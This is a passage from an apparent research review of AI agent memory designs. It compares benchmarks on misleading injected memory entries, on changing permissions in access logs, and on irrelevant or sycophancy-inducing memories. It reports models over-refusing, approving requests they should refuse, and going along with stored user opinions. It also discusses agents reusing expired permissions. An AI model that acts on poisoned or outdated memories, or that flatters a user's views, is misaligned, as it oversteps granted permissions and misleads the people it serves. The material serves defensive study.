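With four misleading statements per fact, the two methods nearly tie, and the reader does slightly better on Wikipedia. The reader's score falls from 100% with six misleading statements per fact to the 0% in the second row with eight, probably because the misleading entries pushed the facts out of the search results. The search returns eight entries, so a fact and six close imitations all fit. But if eight imitations all match the question better than the fact does, the fact ranks ninth and the model never receives it.

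This is a weakness of read-time screening, but the figure comes from a single run, and a search that returned a few more entries might have avoided the collapse. The collapse also doesn't always happen at that ratio. The model couldn't have learned the invented drug figures in training, but with screening it answered 80.2% of those questions correctly, so the search must usually have fetched the right entry. On Wikipedia, it also helped that the model already knew many of the answers.

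Combining the methods didn't reliably help. On the 50 items, it lowered the score from 100% to 93.8% because the screening model sometimes rejected correct facts that the gate had let through. On Wikipedia, it scored 98.2%, slightly better than either method alone.

The main reason for caution is that the misleading statements the gate had to catch were almost all false and were labelled as coming from unreliable sources. Zahn and Chana list outdated information among the distractors in the 50-item test, but it too came from sources with a poor reputation. In a separate run, the source label alone gave a perfect score, while novelty alone gave 58%.

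An expired entry from the developer is more like the errors in another of Zahn and Chana's tests, in which they put incorrect facts into sources marked as verified. Accuracy with the gate fell from 98% to 78% when 5% of the verified sources were wrong, and to 52% when 20% were wrong. They didn't try read-time screening in this test, so we don't know whether a reader would have done better in this case, where the writer is weakest.

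### Permissions that change

*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) addresses temporary permissions much more directly. Its benchmark gives a model a log of numbered events about which services may write to which resources. An event may grant, withdraw or restore access, and some grants expire. A decision by the security office outranks one by the access administrators, which outranks one from the operations console. Many other lines in the log don't change access. The model also receives the rules and must approve or refuse a request at the end of the log.

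The logs come in pairs that differ only in the order of the events that decide the answer, or in one detail of those events, so the correct answer to one log is wrong for the other. This stops a model from scoring well by reacting to alarming words. Guo and Guo average the accuracy on requests the model should approve with the accuracy on requests it should refuse, so guessing scores 50%.

Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, scored 83% after 8 events and 48% after 256. The 32-billion-parameter version fell from 86% after 16 events to 55% after 256. Neither ran out of room in its context window, since a log of 256 events is only about 7,000 tokens. The larger reasoning model gpt-oss-120b scored 95% after 256 events and 87% after 1,024. Guo and Guo repeated the 1,024-event test with different random choices, and it scored 90%.

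So the answer to the second question depends on the model and how much it has to read. Guo and Guo didn't test the leading commercial models as readers, and those would probably handle longer logs. Even so, 87% would be poor for anything that decides who may change a live system.

Most of the damage came from unrelated material. In Guo and Guo's tests, adding events about other permissions made it harder for models to tell the cases apart, and so did lengthening the log with irrelevant lines. Increasing the number of events about the permission in question from 3 to 17 made no measurable difference for two of the mid-sized models. This suggests that in an agent with a large memory, old notes about other projects could make a current permission harder to work out, even if none of them contradicts it.

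The models also tended to refuse more as the logs grew. They had particular trouble with services that had lost access and then regained it. At 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused 11 of 19 requests from such services. Refusing too often is the safer mistake, but Qwen's scores at 256 events imply that it also approved more than a third of the requests it should have refused.

### Why order matters

A memory can make the right answer impossible to find, however good the model that reads it. Suppose that at 1 pm a developer gives an agent permission to deploy without asking, then withdraws it at 2 pm and restores it at 3 pm. At 4 pm the agent may deploy without asking. If the developer had instead repeated the permission at 2 pm and withdrawn it at 3 pm, the agent would have to ask. Both afternoons contain the same three statements with the last two swapped, so if the memory doesn't preserve their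 order, the model cannot determine whether the agent has permission.

If the memory has room for only one statement and selects it by wording, it will keep the same statement on both afternoons. If that statement is the 1 pm permission, the model gets an identical memory each time and must be wrong once. Adding the time doesn't help, because the developer gave that permission at 1 pm in both cases.

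With three statements, a fortunate choice can still give the order away. If the memory kept the withdrawal and its time, a model that knew when the developer had spoken could work out whether anything came later. This gets less likely as the history grows. Guo and Guo consider a permission that someone grants, then alternately withdraws and restores, in $m$ statements altogether. If a memory keeps $b$ of them without regard to order, and the two possible endings are equally common, then

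$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{m-1}$$

When two of 65 statements are kept, the error rate is at least 47%, at best slightly better than a coin toss. The formula applies to any method that scores each statement only by its text, including search by similarity of meaning.

Keeping the newest statement solves this case but fails when some people's decisions outrank others'. If the security office withdraws access and the operations console then grants it, the grant has no effect under the rules. A memory that keeps only the latest statements may hold just the grant. This method was wrong exactly half the time when enough lower-ranking events followed the decisive one to push it out of memory.

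Discarding old entries to save space causes a related problem. Once the security office's withdrawal is deleted, nothing blocks a later grant from the console. An agent's memory could fail in the same way if it dropped the developer's old rule about confirmations but kept the agent's own more recent suggestion.

### Reading an event and applying it

A short running record can lose facts needed later, though it might help a model that has trouble reading a long log. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B keep a ledger of who currently had access and rewrite it after every 16 events, using at most 256 tokens. By event 256, its answers from the ledger were no better than chance. Only 8 of the 80 final ledgers still mentioned the service and resource in the request. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive, and they never came back. It had room to keep more, since the final ledgers averaged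 171 tokens.

When shown single events, one line at a time, the same model extracted every detail correctly from 35,743 of 35,744 lines. Guo and Guo therefore used the model to turn each line into a structured record, and ordinary code to apply the rules and work out the current state. A model then read that state and answered the request.

This table compares the main approaches on the same 80 logs of 256 events. In every row that uses records, Qwen2.5-14B created them from the lines.

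| How the answer was produced | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole log and reasons at length | 64% | 73% |
| Model reads a ledger it kept itself | 50% | 60% |
| Model reads a table it updated from the structured records | 59% | 58% |
| Model reads the state that code worked out from the records | 80% | 84% |
| Model reads only the log lines the answer depends on | 78% | 89% |

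The third row shows where the ledger fails. The models received nearly perfect records of what had changed, but they still lost track when they had to apply the changes themselves. This is a problem for any design in which a model keeps rewriting its own summary of the current situation. A stronger model would probably do better, though Guo and Guo didn't try the ledger with one.

In a related test, Qwen scored 85% when it read only the correct current state and 67% when it also read the full log. An agent that sees a current rule alongside all its past exceptions may have similar difficulty.

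In the last row, the software kept the entire log and, when a request arrived, selected the lines about the service and resource involved, the service's groups, and any limits on when the resource accepted changes. It selected about three lines per request. This worked about as well as having code process every event in advance, so timing seems to matter less than whether the software selects the information the answer depends on.

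Some results qualify that conclusion. On shorter logs of 64 events, phi-4 scored 61% with the selected lines, 31 points lower than with the state computed by code. On a second benchmark, about export shipments, phi-4 also did better with the computed state at 256 events, but did equally well with both methods at 1,024.

Ordinary similarity search was much worse. When Guo and Guo ran the open-source version of Mem0 on the access logs, it fetched the ten memories most similar to each request from anywhere in the log. Qwen answered 46% correctly and phi-4 55%. Mem0 is built for conversations, but here it received one log line at a time, with Qwen2.5-14B extracting the facts. Still, it failed in the way the order argument predicts, because the search found entries about the right resource but did not give priority to the one still in force.

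Processing every event in advance also uses more tokens at first. Turning a log of 256 events into records took about 117,000 tokens, compared with about 7,000 for reading the log once. Later savings make up for this after about 19 requests, or about two if the provider can reuse the instructions repeated in every call. Zahn and Chana's gate avoids most of this processing because it computes its scores without a language model, but those scores don't distinguish between a withdrawal and a grant.

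Both successful methods depend on people knowing the rules. Guo and Guo tested whether a model could supply them by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the written policy and asking it to write the code. Its program disagreed with theirs on 257 of 2,000 test histories. Every disagreement arose because the instructions didn't say whether confirming a withdrawn permission restores it. After Guo and Guo clarified this, the two programs agreed on all 2,000.

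A developer's remarks leave out much more than the lines in the log do. Each log line names a service and a resource, and a grant that expires includes its end point. The method still worked when another model reworded the lines, but the rewording was supposed to keep every fact. Even a careful reader can't tell from "Skip the confirmations, this is a sandbox" whether the permission covers the next sandbox.

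### True memories that don't apply

In the access logs, the model has to work out which permission is current. An agent can also misuse a memory that is current but belongs to a different task. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for this. Each model was given between 4 and 16 facts about a user and then asked a question. In 200 of the cases, a good answer needed none of the facts about other parts of the user's life. A model failed a case if such a fact distorted any of its three replies.

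The median failure rate was 53%. For example, facts about a user's education often appeared in answers about health. In another 200 cases, the question called for a neutral answer but the memory contained the user's opinions or beliefs. The median failure rate there was about 98%, as most models nearly always went along with the user's views. A note that "the user wants confirmations skipped" is arguably closer to these opinions than to an irrelevant fact about education, because it describes what would please the user.

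These rates are much higher than we should expect in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if even one of three replies was bad. The differences between models are more informative. An irrelevant fact intruded in 91% of cases with the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, 18% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4% with GPT-5.2. These are older models, and current ones may well be better.

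A model that ignores its memory will never use an irrelevant fact, so the benchmark also includes 100 cases in which the model should use a stored fact. GPT-5.2 failed to make full use of the relevant facts in 23% of these cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 2%, which suggests that a model can use its memory well and still ignore most irrelevant facts.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried removing irrelevant facts before the model saw them. With a strict threshold for similarity to the question, the average rate of intrusion fell from 50% to zero, but the models then failed 97% of the cases in which they needed a stored fact, up from 20%. When a separate model chose the facts, intrusions fell only from 50% to 31%, and failures to use a needed fact rose only from 19% to 27%. Filtering at reading time therefore involves much the same trade-off as filtering at writing time, even though the question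 is available by then.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at conditions, which matter more for the sandbox permission. It tested six memory systems on conflicting information in simulated conversations spread over four years. Sometimes the user's situation had changed, such as after a house move, and the system should use the new fact. Sometimes a later remark wrongly contradicted something fixed, such as a birthplace, and the system should keep the old fact. Users could also have two preferences that held under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

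For the conditional preferences, the researchers named the preference and asked when it applied. In the billing example, the equivalent question would be when the developer wants confirmations skipped. A system that had saved the permission without "because this is a sandbox" could not answer.

The six systems had different strengths, and they sometimes gave the right answer without retrieving the memory that supported it. Some errors occurred because the right memory was missing, and others because the model had it but didn't use it properly. Both the write path and the read path therefore caused errors, which scoring only the final answers would not have shown. Long histories and similar facts about other people made the systems less accurate.

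MemConflict leaves out the pattern that causes temporary overwrite. Its simulation discourages quick reversals, so a changed fact usually stays changed. Its conditions also recur, as mornings do, unlike the developer's sandbox session, which happens once and ends.

The CIMemories benchmark (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model withholds private details that are inappropriate for a task. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the model receives an invented person's profile and a task such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which details would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in the loan application. *Privacy Collapse* used the benchmark on models trained further for harmless purposes, such as being more helpful, and found that they had become worse at telling necessary details from inappropriate ones. A team that relies on the reader's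 judgment would therefore need to retest that judgment whenever the model changes.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) avoided the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the memories make sense only next to others from the same profile, and much of the released data has no labels. The benchmark is also about who should see a detail, so it can't show whether a model notices that something has ended. A medical history, for example, is just as true on the day of a loan application as before.

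### Consequences for the four views

The evidence for filtering before storage is strongest when bad entries come from recognisably poor sources, such as an anonymous post that an agent read during a background run. The ledger result is more relevant to temporary context from the developer, and it is evidence against letting a model discard whatever looks inactive.

The case for checking at reading time is stronger than the 0% in Zahn and Chana's table suggests, provided the software fetches what the answer depends on. Copilot's citations do something similar for facts about code. However, GitHub didn't report the effect of the citations alone, and a permission has no line of code to cite.

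In Guo and Guo's benchmark about export shipments, the software originally listed a customs clearance as valid "through Event N" and left the model to compare that number with the latest event. At 256 events, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50% and phi-4 scored 55% on cases that depended on expiry. When the software did the comparison and marked the clearance as expired, phi-4 rose to 86%, but Qwen stayed at 50%. There were only 11 pairs of these cases, but the result supports having code enforce an end date instead of showing the date to a model.

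The access logs also provide some evidence that code, rather than the model, should decide permissions. Code that made the final decision from the structured records was right 98% of the time, compared with 80% and 84% when the models read the state and decided. Kenney and colleagues' probes of a vault are still more relevant evidence about secrets, because none of the comparisons in this section involves a working credential.

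Nobody has tested the whole path from a passing remark to a later action. Zahn and Chana's gate had source labels, Guo and Guo's logs gave the expiry points, PersistBench supplied the memories ready-made, and LifeFuse-Mem relied on the researchers' lifetime labels. A suitable experiment would run the same ordinary work sessions through all four designs, with remarks like "skip the confirmations, this is a sandbox" mixed among facts worth keeping. It would give each agent a new task the next day and count how often the agent used an old permission, exposed a token, or had lost something it needed.
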